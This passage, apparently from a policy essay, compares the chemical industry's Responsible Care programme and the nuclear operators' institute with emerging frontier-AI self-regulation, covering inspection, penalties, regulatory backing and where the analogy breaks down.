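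- They added up each facility's emissions of 246 chemicals, weighted by how poisonous each one is. A pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol.
- They calculated how much a facility of that size, in that part of the industry, would normally emit in that year, and compared this with what it did emit.
- They compared how quickly members and non-members improved from year to year, allowing for differences such as size and how well known the firm was.

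Members tended to be larger, better known and more focused on chemicals than other firms. They were also dirtier than others in the same line of business. In King and Lenox's main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members after joining. The difference was not statistically significant under a stricter method, which in effect compares each firm with itself before and after it joined or left. Neither analysis showed any benefit from membership, though the stricter one had little data because few firms joined or left during the period.

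The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half during these years. But after 1990 non-members began cutting emissions faster, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed public attention towards the firms outside it.

They call this kind of effect a "smoke screen". Without a shared code, firms respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders can use the differences to tell which firms are serious. Once all the firms follow the same code, those differences are harder to see. After an accident, a firm that has signed up to the code can also argue that it was following accepted practice and so wasn't negligent. A careless AI company could get the same protection from a framework with all the usual headings, which weakens the argument that similar frameworks make companies easier to compare. Outsiders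 benefit from the similarity only if they can also see what the companies do.

The study has limits. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would make them look dirtier. The researchers measured pollution but not accidents or how firms treated their suppliers. Their models also explained only a small part of the variation in improvement, much of which came from one-off events such as installing new equipment.

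In 2002 the industry responded to follow-up research by saying it had replaced Responsible Care's old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme checked by third parties (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King says a federal government report credited his work with Lenox with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise (Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*). If so, the programme improved partly because outsiders could measure its results and publish the disappointing ones.

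### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Joseph Rees conducted well over 100 interviews for his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, which describes very poor safety practices before the accident and a transformation afterwards, in which the institute played a large part. The title refers to the companies' shared fate. David Victor, a policy scholar at UC San Diego, said in KPBS's *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?* that the industry realised it could do no better than its worst performer.

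The main difference from Responsible Care was inspection. Experts from each company inspected the other companies' plants, so the inspectors knew what to look for. Victor, who sits on the institute's advisory board, argues in *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) that this worked because the institute kept learning separate from punishment. The institute helped companies understand and avoid risks, while the government set binding rules and imposed penalties.

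The institute could still use the power of the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that the institute twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the Commission, which then inspected the plant and in one case ordered a shutdown.

Money may have added to the pressure. Jack Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of the Commission, writes that an American plant outside the institute would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He adds that the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on liability for nuclear accidents, had in effect made the plants one another's insurers. One careless operator could therefore lose the others money as well as public trust.

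The evidence for the institute's success is weaker in one respect than the evidence against Responsible Care. The institute inspected all the commercial reactors in North America, so nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did. Other things also changed after Three Mile Island, and the regulator's role is disputed. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the American watchdog group the Project on Government Oversight, accused the Commission of favouring the industry and leaving some high-priority safety issues open for nearly 20 years. If the regulator was that weak, either the institute was responsible for more of the improvement in safety or safety improved less than its admirers believe.

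### Which of these conditions does frontier AI meet?

King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", meaning people independent of the industry who understand it well enough to judge a company. Frontier AI has parts of a system for imposing such penalties.

| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Nuclear operators' institute | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
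|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Companies assessed themselves | Experts from other companies inspected every plant | Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI, on terms the companies set; outside auditors due at six companies |
| Penalties | Expulsion, never used | A report to the regulator and, according to Devanney, difficulty getting insurance | Fines in California and the EU, none made public by October 2026 |
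| Regulator behind the code | None that enforced it | One that could close a plant | Authorities in California and the EU, with most thresholds left to the companies |
| Coverage | About 160 of 1,500 firms | All commercial reactors in North America | Twelve publishers of frameworks in the last full count |

Inspection is changing fastest. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies that had signed the White House accord met officials on 3 December 2026 to discuss how to carry it out. They agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. If they keep these dates, Meta, NVIDIA and Elon Musk's company will have an outside auditor for the first time under a shared agreement. But each company will choose and pay its own auditor, and the accord has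 no penalty for a bad report. In the nuclear industry, by contrast, inspectors came from companies that would suffer if the inspectors missed something.

Penalties exist on paper, and California's fines go further than anything in Responsible Care. Illinois's audit requirement is a stronger condition. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the White House accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

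It is less clear whether AI has its own gorilla in the closet, a government that can credibly intervene. Victor doubts it, because he thinks the American government may have lost that ability. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* offers some evidence to the contrary, describing a shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 model in the summer of 2026 as proof that Washington can switch off the most powerful models overnight. But a regulator also has to know when to use that power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had its own inspectors and could check the institute's findings before ordering a plant to close.

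The proposed AI standards authority may not provide that backing either. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, suggested in July 2026 that companies voluntarily submit models to a new testing body up to 30 days before release, and that the government make this compulsory once the tests proved reliable. He modelled the body on FINRA, the brokerage industry's regulator, which works under government oversight. Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency with the legal power to block unsafe models. According to The Information, the plan that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now pursuing leaves out the government, so the body would resemble FINRA but have no government regulator overseeing it.

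Meanwhile, companies continue to agree on principles. On 4 December, executives from six of them attended the launch of the Dumfries House Principles for AI at Buckingham Palace (The National, *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology*, 2026). One principle is that developers and deployers should share proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms, but the document isn't meant to shape future regulation. Responsible Care also began with a list of principles, which did not make its members' pollution fall any faster.

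### Where the comparison fails

Nuclear operators could help one another without much risk to their business. King and Lenox cite Rees's point that few companies were involved and that government regulation limited competition between them. AI companies compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely, and some can cite a rival's weaker safeguards as a reason to lower their own. Victor expects that few would lend their best engineers to inspect a competitor, or let a competitor's engineers in. He suggests a permanent, well-paid staff of independent engineers who care about keeping AI under control.

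Results are also harder to measure in AI. King and Lenox could count pounds of pollution because American law required factories to report them, but they warned that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. There is no public count of the harm that safeguards on AI models have prevented, and there are only a few incidents to learn from, so an AI version of Responsible Care could fail for years before anyone could show it.

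King and Lenox also contrast chemical companies with fishermen, who lose their own catch if they overfish and so have a direct reason to keep to a limit. A chemical company suffers from its pollution mainly through its reputation, so an industry association can protect its members by improving public opinion without reducing pollution. An AI-assisted pandemic would hurt AI companies' own staff and owners along with everyone else. But for less extreme harms, AI companies are more like chemical manufacturers than fishermen, and an industry code could improve their reputation without making their models any safer.

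Finally, a nuclear plant stays in one place, so inspectors can visit every reactor, and Victor says that an international body of the same kind now helps to review nearly all of them. Hassabis wanted his standards to apply to every frontier model, wherever it came from, but TechCentral points out that he didn't explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models. Some of those developers also publish their models' weights, and once people have downloaded a model, no regulator can shut it down as the Commission shut down a plant.
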